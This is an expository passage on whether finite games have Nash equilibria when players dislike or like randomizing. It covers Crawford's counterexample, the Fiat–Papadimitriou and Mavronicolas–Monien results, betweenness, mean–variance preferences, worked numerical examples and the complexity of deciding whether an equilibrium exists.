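Even's best replies here are to pass with probability ½ and divide the other ½ between heads and tails in any way, so the set of best replies is still convex. None of Even's three pure strategies is itself a best reply, even though the best replies are mixtures of them. The game has an equilibrium in which Even passes with probability ½ and plays heads and tails with probability ¼ each, while Odd plays heads and tails with probability ½ each.

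But Even must be able to stick to the outcome of the draw. If the draw comes up "pass", Even has a sure 0.5, which is worth less than the 0.53 of the mixture, and would like to draw again. Crawford therefore assumes that players can commit to the result of their own randomizing. An expected-utility maximizer would not be tempted to draw again, because all the strategies in an optimal mixture are equally good.

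### Why the 1951 map needs more

In the game with passing, suppose Even passes for certain and Odd plays each side of the coin with probability one half. Each of Even's pure strategies, including passing, is worth 0.5, so all of Even's gains are zero. Odd loses 0.5 with either side of the coin, so Odd's gains are zero too. Nash's map therefore leaves this pair of strategies unchanged, but the pair is not an equilibrium, because Even would do better with the mixture.

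The map has many such false fixed points. It leaves a pair unchanged whenever Odd plays heads and tails with equal probability and Even shows a coin with probability *t*, with heads and tails equally likely. Only the pair with *t* = ½ is an equilibrium. At the others, Even can improve only by switching to a mixed strategy, and the map tests only switches to pure strategies.

If Even dislikes risk instead, the argument breaks at a different step. Suppose Even now values a lottery at its mean *minus* half its variance, and has to pay Odd 0.5 to pass. If Odd mixes half and half, each of Even's three pure strategies is worth −0.5, but any mixture of passing with the other two is worth less. For example, playing all three with probability 1/3 each is worth −0.5 − 1/36.

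Every pure strategy would then be better than Even's mixture by 1/36. The map adds 1/36 to each probability and divides by 1 + 3/36, which gives 13/36 ÷ 13/12 = 1/3 again. So the map leaves the mixture unchanged even though Even would gain by switching to any pure strategy. Nash's argument relies on a "least profitable" strategy in the support that does no better than the mixture, and here there is none.

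Fiat and Papadimitriou give a map that handles players who like mixtures. Each player moves from the current strategy *x* to the mixed strategy *z* that maximizes

*V*(*z*) − ‖*z* − *x*‖²,

where *V* is the player's valuation, given what the others do, and ‖*z* − *x*‖² is the squared distance between the two strategies, that is, the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities. They assume that *V* is concave in the player's own probabilities, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the average of the values of its parts. The squared distance makes the whole expression strictly concave, so there is exactly one best *z*, and it changes continuously with everyone's strategies. Brouwer's theorem then gives a fixed point.

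This fixed point is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that some player could gain *d* > 0 by switching from *x* to a strategy *z*. By concavity, moving a fraction *t* of the way towards *z* gains at least *td*. The penalty for moving is *t*² times the squared distance from *x* to *z*. For small enough *t* the gain is larger than the penalty, so the map would move the player, and *x* would not be fixed.

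When Even passes for certain in the original game with passing, this map raises the probability of showing a coin from 0 to 1/26 (about 0.04). The second step raises it to about 0.07, and after nine steps it is about 0.26. Each step shortens the distance to ½ by one thirteenth, so repeating the map leads to the equilibrium here, though the proof does not guarantee this.

Fiat and Papadimitriou also show that the problem of finding an equilibrium stays in PPAD if a computer can solve each player's maximization efficiently.

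Other continuous maps can also be used to prove that an equilibrium exists for ordinary payoffs. *Satisficing behavior, Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem and Nash Equilibrium* (Becker and Chakrabarti, 2005) uses a map that takes each player to a better reply rather than a best one. It covers finite games and games with a continuum of strategies.

Fiat and Papadimitriou assume concavity, which is stronger than quasi-concavity and depends on which numbers we use to represent the player's preferences. For the player with square-root utility, we can value each lottery at the sure amount of money that is just as good. An even chance of 9 dollars or nothing is then worth 2.25 dollars, while the average of the two outcomes' values is 4.50 dollars. This valuation isn't concave, but it ranks lotteries exactly as average utility does, so the best replies and equilibria are the same. Quasi-concavity depends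 only on the ranking, so this valuation is still quasi-concave.

Mavronicolas and Monien give a similar example for players who minimize costs, for whom convex rather than concave valuations guarantee an equilibrium. The valuation in their example is concave, yet every game has an equilibrium because the valuation is an increasing function of an expected cost.

### Concave in money and concave in probabilities

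Economists often describe a risk-averse person as someone with a concave utility function, meaning that each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. This concavity is in amounts of money, and the person's valuation can still be exactly linear in the probabilities. Nash's theorem therefore applies unchanged to a player whose utility is the square root of money. The concavity and quasi-concavity used in the existence proofs are in the probabilities, where they express a liking for mixtures.

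As Fiat and Papadimitriou warn, variance is convex in the payoffs and concave in the probabilities. Suppose one asset pays 2 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while another pays 2 on heads and 4 on tails. Each has a variance of 1. Someone who owns half of each averages the payoffs and gets 2 either way, so the variance is 0. Someone who tosses a second coin to decide which one to own averages the probabilities and gets 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the variance is 2.

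A player who subtracts the variance is therefore cautious about money and dislikes mixtures, so a game between such players may have no equilibrium. One who adds the variance likes both risk and mixtures, and every finite game between such players has an equilibrium. Crawford points out that a risk-averse player can still like mixtures, and compares this to a shopper's taste for a varied basket of goods. Caution itself is therefore not the problem.

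For example, suppose a fund manager has to satisfy two partners and judges each lottery by whichever partner rates it lower. One partner rates a lottery by the average number of dollars, and the other by the average of twice the square root of the dollars. They rate a sure 2 dollars at 2 and 2.83 respectively, and a one-in-three chance of 9 dollars at 3 and 2. The manager therefore values both lotteries at 2. A coin toss between them gets ratings of 2.5 and 2.41, so the manager values it at 2.41 and prefers it to either lottery.

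This manager is also risk-averse. Spreading out the payoffs without changing their average leaves the first partner's rating the same and lowers the second partner's, so it never raises the manager's rating, which is the lower of the two. Because both partners' ratings are linear in the probabilities, the lower one is continuous and concave in them, so the existence theorem applies.

### Betweenness

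Betweenness, an axiom introduced by Chew Soo Hong, is weaker than independence but still rules out both a liking for mixtures and a dislike of them. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel 1986) works out what follows when it replaces independence. Under betweenness, a player who prefers P to Q ranks every mixture that gives both positive probability strictly between them. A player who is indifferent between P and Q is also indifferent between each of them and every mixture of the two. The player's valuation is therefore both quasi-concave and quasi-convex, where quasi-convex means that a mixture is never better than the better of its parts.

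Independence, unlike betweenness, also constrains how the player ranks mixtures of P and Q with a third lottery. With three possible payoffs, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle and connect the lotteries that the player finds equally good. Under expected utility, this gives parallel straight lines. Under betweenness, the lines are still straight but need not be parallel. In Dekel's representation, the player acts like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function changes from one line to the next.

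A player might average money but count the probability of getting nothing twice. The value of a lottery is then the sum of weight × probability × payoff, divided by the sum of weight × probability, where the weight is 2 for a payoff of zero and 1 for any other. This player values a sure 3,000 dollars at 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000 at 3,200/1.2, or about 2,667, and so takes the sure amount.

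If both chances fall to a quarter of what they were, the preference reverses. A 25 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 750/1.75, or about 429, and a 20 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 800/1.8, or about 444. The reversal violates independence, because we only mixed each lottery with the same three-in-four chance of nothing. Reversals like this are among the observations that the French economist Maurice Allais raised against expected utility in the 1950s.

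The player's preferences still satisfy betweenness. The value of a mixture always lies between the two lotteries' values because it is a weighted average of them, though the weights differ from the mixing probabilities.

Betweenness implies quasi-concavity, so the 1950 proof covers all players whose preferences satisfy betweenness and whose valuations are continuous. Nash's 1951 map also works for them unchanged. By quasi-concavity, a mixed strategy is at least as good as the worst pure strategy in its support. That pure strategy therefore has zero gain, which forces all gains to be zero at a fixed point. By quasi-convexity, no mixed strategy beats the best pure one, so a player who cannot gain by switching to a pure strategy cannot gain at all. Neither step requires the payoff to be an average.

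Fiat and Papadimitriou's theorem, by contrast, does not apply to this player, because no renumbering of the preferences makes the valuation concave when the indifference lines in the triangle are straight but not parallel.

Betweenness combines quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity, but only quasi-concavity matters for the existence of an equilibrium. Dekel notes that if a player's preferences are strictly quasi-convex anywhere, some mixed strategy is worse than one of the pure strategies it uses. The player will then refuse to mix, even in a game where an equilibrium requires it.

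## How can a finite game have no equilibrium?

In his 1990 paper, Crawford gave an example of a game with two players and two strategies each that has no equilibrium because one player refuses to mix.

### Crawford's game

One player, Row, chooses up or down. The other, Column, chooses left or right and pays Row the amount in the table, where *r* is a positive number.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
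|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 1 | 0 |
| Row plays down | 0 | *r* |

In this form of matching pennies, Row wins when the players match, but the amount can depend on which way they match. If both players care only about their average payoff, the only equilibrium is for Row to play up and Column to play left with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) each. When *r* is 2, both probabilities are 2/3 and Row wins 2/3 on average.

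Crawford assumes that both players respect dominance, meaning that they always prefer to shift probability from a lower payoff to a higher one. He also assumes that at least one of them has strictly quasi-convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two different lotteries is always worse than the better of the two. Under these assumptions, the game has no equilibrium if *r* is not 1.

Suppose Column plays left for certain. Row can get a sure payoff of 1 by playing up, and any other strategy shifts some probability from a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0, so up is the only best reply by dominance. The same reasoning works for every pure strategy of either player, so the best reply to a pure strategy is always pure. But no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. Column's best reply to up is right, Row's best reply to right is down, Column's best reply to down is left, and Row's best reply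 to left is up. So both players would have to mix in any equilibrium.

Now suppose that Row has strictly quasi-convex preferences and that Column mixes. Up gives Row a chance of 1 and down gives a chance of *r*. These are different lotteries because *r* is not 1, so any mixture of them is worse than the better one. Row therefore never mixes, and there is no equilibrium. The same argument works with the roles exchanged if Column is the player who dislikes mixing. In either case, the other player can be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

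### A worked example

Suppose *r* is 2, Column cares only about the average payoff, and Row, who mildly dislikes risk, values a lottery at its mean minus one quarter of its variance. Moving a little probability from a payoff *z* to a slightly higher one changes Row's value at the rate 1 − (*z* − mean)/2, which is never negative because the payoffs lie between 0 and 2. Row therefore respects dominance and has none of the oddities that mean minus variance produced in matching pennies.

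To see what mixing costs Row, suppose that up yields a lottery with mean *μ*₁ and down yields one with mean *μ*₂, and that Row plays up with probability *x*. The variance is the average of the squared payoffs minus the square of the mean. The average of the squares is linear in *x*, so only the square of the mean makes a difference, and

*xμ*₁² + (1 − *x*)*μ*₂² − (*xμ*₁ + (1 − *x*)*μ*₂)² = *x*(1 − *x*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)².

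The variance of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two variances by this amount. The mean has no such extra term. Row therefore values the mixture at the weighted average of the values of up and down, minus

¼ *x*(1 − *x*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)².

This is the penalty for mixing. It arises because Row is uncertain about which of the two lotteries will come up, as well as about its result. If the two lotteries have the same mean, the penalty is zero.

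Let Column play left with probability *y*. Up then has mean *y* and variance *y*(1 − *y*), while down has mean 2(1 − *y*) and variance 4*y*(1 − *y*). Row's values are

- up: *y* − ¼*y*(1 − *y*)
- down: 2(1 − *y*) − *y*(1 − *y*)

They are equal when 3*y*² − 15*y* + 8 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is (15 − √129)/6, or about 0.607. The table shows Row's values at this point and on either side of it.

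| Probability of left | Up | Down | Fair coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.750 | 0.578 |
| 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.545 |
| 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.390 | 0.518 |

At 0.607, up has a mean of 0.607 and down a mean of 0.786. Down's greater risk cancels out its higher mean, so the two are equally good. A fair coin toss between them is worse than either by ¼ × ¼ × 0.179², or 0.002.

Row's best reply is down when *y* is below 0.607 and up when it is above. At 0.607 both are best replies, but no mixture of them is. Column pays an average of *x* for left and 2(1 − *x*) for right, so Column is willing to mix only if *x* is 2/3. Row never plays up with probability 2/3, so Column never mixes in an equilibrium. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium either, because one player would always do better by switching. Fiat and Papadimitriou describe the same jump from one pure best reply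 to the other for a player who subtracts the whole variance.

Any positive weight on the variance would do in place of one quarter. Row can mix only if the two pure strategies have equal means, because otherwise the mixture is worse than the better of the two. The means are equal only when *y* is 2/3. But then up has variance 2/9 and down has variance 8/9, so Row strictly prefers up, however small the weight. Mavronicolas and Monien use this argument to show that a version of the game has no equilibrium for any positive weight on the variance or the standard deviation. Their players minimize costs, but the game is the same as this one with the players' roles exchanged, the stakes rescaled and a constant added to every cost.

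But mean minus variance doesn't always penalize mixing. An even chance of +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a one-in-five chance of 2 with −½ otherwise. Every mixture of these lotteries also has mean 0 and variance 1, so Row likes them all equally. This can't happen in Crawford's game, because when the only payoffs are 0, 1 and 2, the mean and variance determine the lottery. Fiat and Papadimitriou's definition of strict convexity requires a penalty for mixing any two different lotteries, and Mavronicolas and Monien point out that variance does not meet it. They replace it with a weaker condition that requires a penalty only when the means differ, and variance does meet that.

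### Why *r* = 1 is an exception

If *r* is 1, the game is matching pennies with different stakes. When both players choose each action with probability one half, neither can change the probabilities of the outcomes by switching strategies, so this is an equilibrium whatever the players' valuations, as in matching pennies.

In a footnote, Crawford cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that a finite two-person zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player can change the distribution of payoffs exactly when each payoff appears equally often in every row of the table, and equally often in every column. Few games meet this condition. It holds when *r* = 1, since each row and each column contains one 1 and one 0, but fails when *r* = 2, since the payoff 1 appears in the top row but not in the bottom one.

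Crawford finds it "somewhat startling" that a game can have an equilibrium when all the games near it have none. This is consistent with continuity, which implies that if a sequence of games approaches a limit and each has an equilibrium, the limit of those equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game, but not that an equilibrium survives a small change in the payoffs.

The change is also more gradual than it looks. When *r* = 1.1 and Row still subtracts a quarter of the variance, Row is indifferent between up and down if left has probability 0.518, where their mean payoffs are 0.518 and 0.531. Column is willing to mix when Row plays up with probability 0.524. If they play these two mixtures, Column cannot gain by switching, and Row can gain only about 0.00001. This gain shrinks to zero as *r* approaches 1, even though the existence of an exact equilibrium changes abruptly at *r* = 1.

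### Where the existence proofs break

Nash's 1950 proof requires the set of best replies to be convex. In the worked example, when Row plays up with probability 2/3 and Column plays left with probability 0.607, every strategy is a best reply for Column, but Row's only best replies are up and down. In the square of all pairs of mixed strategies, the set of best replies is therefore two opposite edges without the points between them. This set isn't convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. The theorem's other conditions still hold, because a best reply always exists and the graph of the best-reply correspondence is closed.

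Each player's best replies form a curve in the square. Column's curve crosses the square at *x* = 2/3. Row's curve runs along the edge *x* = 0 until *y* reaches 0.607, then jumps to the edge *x* = 1. The curves could meet only inside the gap left by this jump, so the game has no equilibrium. If we fill the gap with the missing mixtures, the curves meet at a pair that Crawford reinterprets as an equilibrium in beliefs.

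The map in Nash's 1951 proof is still continuous, so Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point. This game has exactly one, in which Row plays up with probability 2/3 and Column plays left with probability 0.6074. It is not an equilibrium, because Row would gain 0.0021 by switching to up or 0.0011 by switching to down. The map adds these gains to the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and divides by 1.0032. The gains are in the same two-to-one ratio as the probabilities, so the probabilities stay the same.

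Every pure strategy is better than the mixture, as it was for the risk-averse Even who could pay to pass. Nash's argument relies on the "least profitable" strategy in a mixture being no better than the mixture itself, so it fails here.

Fiat and Papadimitriou's map also lets a player consider mixed strategies, with a penalty for changing strategy. In this game the map is continuous, and its only fixed point has Row playing up with probability 2/3 and Column playing left with probability 20/33 (about 0.606). This is not an equilibrium either, because against Column's strategy up is worth 0.5464 to Row and down 0.5491, while Row's mixture is worth only 0.5455.

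This mixture is Row's worst response to Column's strategy. Row's value, plotted against the probability of up, is a shallow valley with the fixed point at the bottom. A small step in either direction gains almost nothing, and less than the penalty for moving. For a player who likes mixtures, a flat spot like this would be a maximum. Fiat and Papadimitriou's proof avoids the problem by assuming concavity.

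### How large is the failure?

An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. When Row plays up with probability 2/3 and Column plays left with probability 0.607, Column can gain nothing, and Row can gain only

¼ × 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.179² ≈ 0.0018.

Up and down are each worth 0.547 to Row, so a gain of 0.002 is about a third of one percent. No other pair of strategies does noticeably better. For practical purposes the game has an equilibrium, since a real player is unlikely to change strategy for such a small gain.

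Fiat and Papadimitriou note that if a game has no equilibrium, there is some threshold below which no ε gives an ε-equilibrium, and they propose this threshold as a measure of how unstable the game is. When the full variance is subtracted, they write, it is easy to choose *r* so that the threshold is "some 10% of the total value", which they call a strong motive for chaotic behavior. They don't define "total value".

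With *r* = 2 and the full variance subtracted, Row is indifferent between up and down when left has probability 0.423. Their mean payoffs are then 0.423 and 1.155, much further apart than before. If Row plays up with probability 2/3, mixing lowers Row's value by 2/9 × 0.732², or about 0.12, which is two thirds of the 0.179 that either pure strategy is worth to Row. Row can reduce this loss by playing up a little more often, though this makes Column somewhat worse off. The smallest ε that can be reached is about 0.10, which is 5 percent of the largest payoff, or 15 percent of the average that Row would win if both players cared only about averages.

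So the failure can be large, but the player who produces it has peculiar preferences. Like Even in matching pennies, this Row would rather have the lower payoff for certain than a one-in-four chance of the higher one. The stakes also matter, because multiplying all payoffs by four multiplies the mean by four and the variance by sixteen. Someone who subtracts a quarter of the variance from the mean therefore plays for 4 and 8 dollars exactly as someone who subtracts all of it plays for 1 and 2. At the higher stakes, mixing costs about 48 cents.

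Large failures can occur even when no player violates dominance. Suppose Row is like the fund manager described earlier, but judges each lottery by whichever of two partners rates it *higher* rather than lower. One partner wants to win something and has a utility of 1 for winning either 1 or 2. The other cares only about the big prize, with a utility of 2 for winning 2 and 0 for winning 1. Neither partner ever prefers a lower payoff to a higher one, so moving probability to higher payoffs never lowers the manager's value for a lottery.

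If Column plays left with probability 2/3, the manager values up at 2/3, which is the first partner's rating, and down at 2/3, which is the second partner's. A mixture that plays up two thirds of the time gets ratings of 5/9 and 2/9, because each partner rates one of the two strategies lower. The manager values the mixture at 5/9, the higher of the two, and would gain 1/9 by switching to either pure strategy. Every best reply is pure here too, so there is no equilibrium.

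The table compares the three versions of Row, always with *r* = 2 and a Column who cares about the average.

| How Row values a lottery | Probability of left at which Row is indifferent | Value of up or down there | Row's gain from not mixing | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus ¼ variance | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.423 | 0.179 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| Higher of two partners' ratings | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.095 |

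The fourth column assumes that Row plays up with probability 2/3, which makes Column willing to mix. The manager's failure is almost as large as the one under mean minus variance. Its size depends on how much worse a mixture is than its parts, and a player can dislike mixtures a great deal without violating dominance.

### Why the game needs three payoffs

Crawford's game has three payoffs, 0, 1 and *r*. A game with only two payoffs can lack an equilibrium only if some player violates dominance. If every outcome is either good or bad, the probability of the good outcome fully describes a lottery. A player who respects dominance wants this probability to be as high as possible, and so ranks lotteries exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. Nash's theorem then applies, whatever numbers the player's valuation assigns to the lotteries.

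Georgiou, Mavronicolas and Monien (2020), in *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations*, worked out what happens without dominance. Their players minimize costs, which are either low or high. In one of their games, each player has three strategies. The first two form a game of matching pennies, and the third gives a player the high cost for certain if the opponent plays either of the first two. Players who minimize expected cost would play each of the first two strategies with probability one half and never play the third.

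Now suppose that both players consider an even chance of the two costs worse than the high cost for certain. They would then leave the matching pennies part for the third strategy. But if Row plays the third strategy, Column can get the low cost by playing it too. Row can then get the low cost by going back to the first strategy, Column responds with the second, and the cycle through the matching pennies part starts again. Georgiou and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium exactly when the players have this preference. If players add a multiple of the variance to their expected cost, this happens when the multiple times the difference between the two costs is more than 2.

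Mean minus variance in ordinary matching pennies is on the borderline, since the multiple is 1 and the payoffs differ by 2, so Even was indifferent between an even bet and a sure loss. Georgiou and colleagues show that in the borderline case, every two-player game with two costs and three strategies each has an equilibrium. They also show that if some gamble is worse than incurring the high cost for certain, and the even chance is not exactly on the borderline, then some game with two costs has no equilibrium, though that game may need more than three strategies.

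### A player who looks only at the worst case

All the failures so far come from a player who dislikes mixing. A game may also have no equilibrium when every player's preferences are quasi-concave, if some player's valuation is not continuous.

Again *r* = 2 and Row cares only about the average payoff, but Column now cares only about the worst payoff that has any chance of happening. The worst payoff in a mixture of two lotteries is the worse of their two worst payoffs, so the mixture is as good as the worse lottery. Column's preferences are therefore quasi-concave. They aren't continuous, because a loss of 2 counts in full at any positive probability, however small, but not at all at probability zero.

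If Row plays up for certain, Column loses 1 by playing left and nothing by playing right. Any mixture has a worst case of losing 1, so right is the only best reply. If Row plays down with any positive probability, Column could lose 2 by playing right but at most 1 by playing left. Column could also lose 2 with a mixture, so left is the only best reply. Column therefore always has exactly one best reply, and it is pure. Row's best reply to a pure strategy is also pure, and these best replies form a cycle as before, so there is no equilibrium.

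Every set of best replies in this game is convex, because Column always has a single best reply and Row maximizes an average. The game violates the closed-graph condition of the 1950 proof. If Row plays up with probability 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 and so on, Column's best reply is left every time. But in the limit, where Row plays up for certain, left is no longer a best reply.

Unlike the earlier examples, this game has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. Suppose Column plays left and Row plays up with probability 1 − ε. The small chance of down is enough to deter Column from playing right, so left is a best reply. Row wins 1 − ε on average and could win 1 by always playing up, a gain of only ε. But then Column would no longer risk facing down and would switch to right.

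Fiat and Papadimitriou's claim that a game without an equilibrium has a positive threshold therefore requires continuous valuations. When valuations are continuous, the largest gain available to any player is a continuous function on a compact set, so it has a smallest value. That value is positive if the game has no equilibrium, because strategies that made it zero would be an equilibrium. Column's valuation jumps, which lets the largest gain get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

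The worst-case player is also the limit of a series of expected-utility maximizers. Suppose that Column's utility for losing an amount *L* is −*e*^(*kL*), where a larger *k* means more fear of large losses. For each *k* the game has an equilibrium, in which Column plays left with probability 2/3 and Row plays up with probability

(*e*ᵏ + 1)/(*e*ᵏ + 2).

In equilibrium, Row plays up with probability 0.788 when *k* is 1, 0.993 when *k* is 5 and 0.99995 when *k* is 10. The more Column fears the large loss, the less often Row has to play down to keep Column willing to mix. As *k* grows without bound, Column's preferences approach those of the worst-case player, and the equilibria approach a pair of strategies in which Row always plays up and Column plays left with probability 2/3. That pair is not an equilibrium for a worst-case Column, who would play right if Row always played up.

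## How common is the failure, and can it be detected?

The failure in Crawford's game at *r* = 2 survives tiny changes to the payoffs, while the equilibrium at *r* = 1 does not. More generally, when players dislike mixing, almost no game has an equilibrium in which anyone mixes, and it can be very hard to tell whether a given game is an exception.

### Games in general position

Fiat and Papadimitriou proved that a player with a strictly convex valuation plays a pure strategy in every equilibrium of a game in general position. A valuation is strictly convex if a mixture of two strategies that lead to different lotteries is always worth less than the weighted average of their values. A game is in general position if no two pure strategies of the same player lead to the same lottery, whatever mixed strategies the other players use.

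Suppose the player mixes several pure strategies. Because they lead to different lotteries, the mixture is worth less than the weighted average of their values, which is at most the value of the best one. The player would therefore gain by always playing the best one, so the mixture is not a best reply.

Matching pennies is not in general position, since heads and tails lead to the same lottery when the opponent tosses a fair coin. A game is in general position if each player's payoffs are all different, because two pure strategies then have no payoff in common. Crawford's game shows that this condition isn't necessary, since the payoff 0 appears in both rows but up and down lead to the same lottery only if *r* is 1.

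If we choose payoffs at random from a continuous range, the probability that any two are equal is zero, so almost all games are in general position. Fiat and Papadimitriou point out that, similarly, if players make small random errors in judging their payoffs, the game they think they are playing will almost always be in general position. The economist Klaus Ritzberger had already shown in 1996 that mixed equilibria disappear for certain risk-averse players who distort probabilities before averaging.

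Players who prefer a higher sure payoff to a lower one have the same pure equilibria as players who maximize their expected payoff. So the share of games with no equilibrium is the share with no pure equilibrium.

With two players and *n* strategies each, an outcome is a pure equilibrium if Row's payoff is the highest of the *n* in its column and Column's is the highest in its row. If all payoffs are independent, this has probability 1/*n*². There are *n*² outcomes, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. For large *n*, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability that there are none is about 1/*e*, or 0.37. Fiat and Papadimitriou conclude that about 37 percent of all games have no equilibrium when the players are risk-averse.

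This figure is a limit for large games with unrelated payoffs. The table gives the share of smaller random games, and of random zero-sum games, that have no pure equilibrium.

| Strategies per player | Independent payoffs | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 99.99% |

A pure equilibrium is rare in all but the smallest games when the players' interests are opposed. When both players always receive the same payoff as each other, the outcome where that payoff is highest is always a pure equilibrium. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular kind of game.

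### Mean minus variance is not strictly convex

Fiat and Papadimitriou's main example of a strictly convex valuation is mean minus variance, but it doesn't meet their definition, because mixing two lotteries with the same mean and variance leaves the valuation unchanged. Mavronicolas and Monien showed this with a game in which Row has two strategies and Column has four. The table gives their payoffs for Row, along with payoffs for Column that make the example an equilibrium. Its top row gives the probability that Column plays each strategy.

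| | A (1/4) | B (1/4) | C (1/10) | D (2/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4.5, 1 | 3.5, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Down | 0, −1 | 0, −2 | 5, −3 | 3.75, −4 |

Up gives Row a quarter chance each of 4.5 and 3.5, and down gives a 1/10 chance of 5 and a 2/5 chance of 3.75. Both lotteries have mean 2 and mean squared payoff 8.125, so both have variance 4.125. If Row values a lottery at its mean minus a multiple of its variance, Row is indifferent between up, down and every mixture of the two, whatever the multiple.

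Suppose Row tosses a fair coin and Column cares only about the average. Each of Column's strategies averages 0, so Column is willing to mix them as shown. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which a mean-minus-variance player mixes. The game is in general position, because 0 is the only payoff up and down share, and no strategy of Column's guarantees a payoff of 0 from both. Fiat and Papadimitriou's theorem is therefore false for mean minus variance.

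The theorem is correct, and some valuations satisfy its condition, though Mavronicolas and Monien note that Fiat and Papadimitriou gave no example. One such valuation is the mean plus a tenth of the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible payoffs. It adds 0.1 for a sure payoff and 0.05 for an even chance of two payoffs, so the player would accept a slightly lower mean for a more predictable payoff.

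The equilibrium in the table is also fragile. If we change Column's payoffs by small random amounts, no mixture by Row makes more than two of Column's strategies tie for best, so Column has only one probability to adjust. Row will mix only if up and down have equal means and equal variances, and one probability cannot in general satisfy both conditions.

### The theorem for mean–variance players

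*Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* (Brautbar, Kearns and Syed, 2010) proves a theorem based on this observation. If the payoffs of a finite two-player game are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and both players have mean–variance preferences, then with probability 1 the game has no equilibrium in which either player mixes.

Their definition of mean–variance preferences has three conditions. The valuation depends only on the mean and variance of the payoff and never falls when the mean rises. It is convex in the player's own probabilities, so a mixture is worth at most the weighted average of its parts. If the valuation is constant over a convex set of the player's strategies, the mean and the variance are also constant over that set. The mean minus any positive multiple of the variance or the standard deviation meets all three conditions.

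Suppose a mixed best reply *x* were better than some other mixture *z* of the pure strategies it uses. Because *x* gives each of these strategies positive probability, the line from *z* to *x* can be extended slightly past *x* to another mixture *w*. By convexity, the value of *x* is at most a weighted average of the values of *z* and *w*, so *w* must be better than *x*. That is impossible because *x* is a best reply, so all mixtures of these pure strategies are equally good. By the third part of the definition, the pure strategies then all have the same mean and variance.

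Suppose one player mixes *k* pure strategies and the opponent mixes at most *k*. Requiring the first player's *k* strategies to have equal means puts *k* − 1 conditions on the opponent's probabilities, and requiring equal variances adds another *k* − 1. The opponent has at most *k* − 1 free probabilities, so there are at least twice as many conditions as unknowns. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that all the conditions can be met is zero. In Crawford's game with *r* = 2, for example, the variances differ at the only probability that makes the means equal.

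The argument uses only one player's payoffs, so it also covers random zero-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs are not independent. Brautbar and colleagues find the result especially surprising there because both players face the same variance, yet subtracting the same term from both players' values eliminates nearly all the equilibria.

Pure equilibria are one exception to the theorem, since they remain equilibria, as they do for strictly convex valuations. In a version of chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve, 7 for daring while the other swerves, 2 for swerving while the other dares, and 0 if both dare. Players who care only about their average payoff have two pure equilibria and a third in which each dares with probability 1/3. For players who maximize mean minus variance, the first two are still equilibria but the third is not, because when the other driver dares with probability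 1/3, daring and swerving have the same mean payoff but daring has a much higher variance.

Degenerate games such as matching pennies are the other exception. When each player tosses a fair coin, the variance is already 1, the largest possible in the game, so a player's own randomizing adds nothing to it. Brautbar and colleagues call such a variance "saturated".

They also list a version of the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance, as a mean–variance preference. It is the mean divided by one plus the standard deviation. They omit the proof, and Mavronicolas and Monien report that this ratio is not convex. For example, a 20 percent chance of 1, with 0 otherwise, has a ratio of 0.143, and a sure 0 has a ratio of 0. If the ratio were convex, an even mixture of the two would have a ratio of at most 0.071, but it has a ratio of 0.077.

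The conclusion still holds if the best ratio a player can reach, *c*, is positive. No strategy has a ratio above *c*, so the mean minus *c* times the standard deviation is at most *c* for every strategy and equals *c* for best replies. A best reply under the Sharpe ratio therefore also maximizes this difference with *c* held fixed, and the proof applies to that objective.

All these results concern exact equilibria. Brautbar and colleagues left open whether an approximate equilibrium always exists. In Crawford's game with a quarter of the variance subtracted, the failure was worth only 0.002 to Row. Failures are common, but many may be too small to notice.

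### Two kinds of hard problem

When players maximize expected utility, a game always has an equilibrium. The hard part is finding one, a problem that belongs to the class PPAD. A typical PPAD problem resembles the walk through rooms and doors that proves Sperner's lemma. We get a starting place and a short program that computes, for any place, the next and previous places on its path. The path from the starting place must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end other than the start. The number of places can grow exponentially with the length of the program, so following the path may take far too long.

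Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players who maximize expected utility, and it stays in PPAD if their valuations are instead concave and a computer can maximize them efficiently.

If players dislike mixing, a game may have no equilibrium, so whether it has one becomes a real yes-or-no question. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The assignment is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. NP-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness, because a fast method for all of NP would also give one for PPAD, while nobody knows whether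 the reverse is true.

Fiat and Papadimitriou announced in 2010 that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-complete for several valuations, including mean minus variance. If so, they wrote, players without an equilibrium "can't even realize their predicament". Mavronicolas and Monien later found mistakes in the proof. Fiat and Papadimitriou replied in 2015 that the proof "has gaps and errors, which we believe can be fixed", but said they had not yet fixed them.

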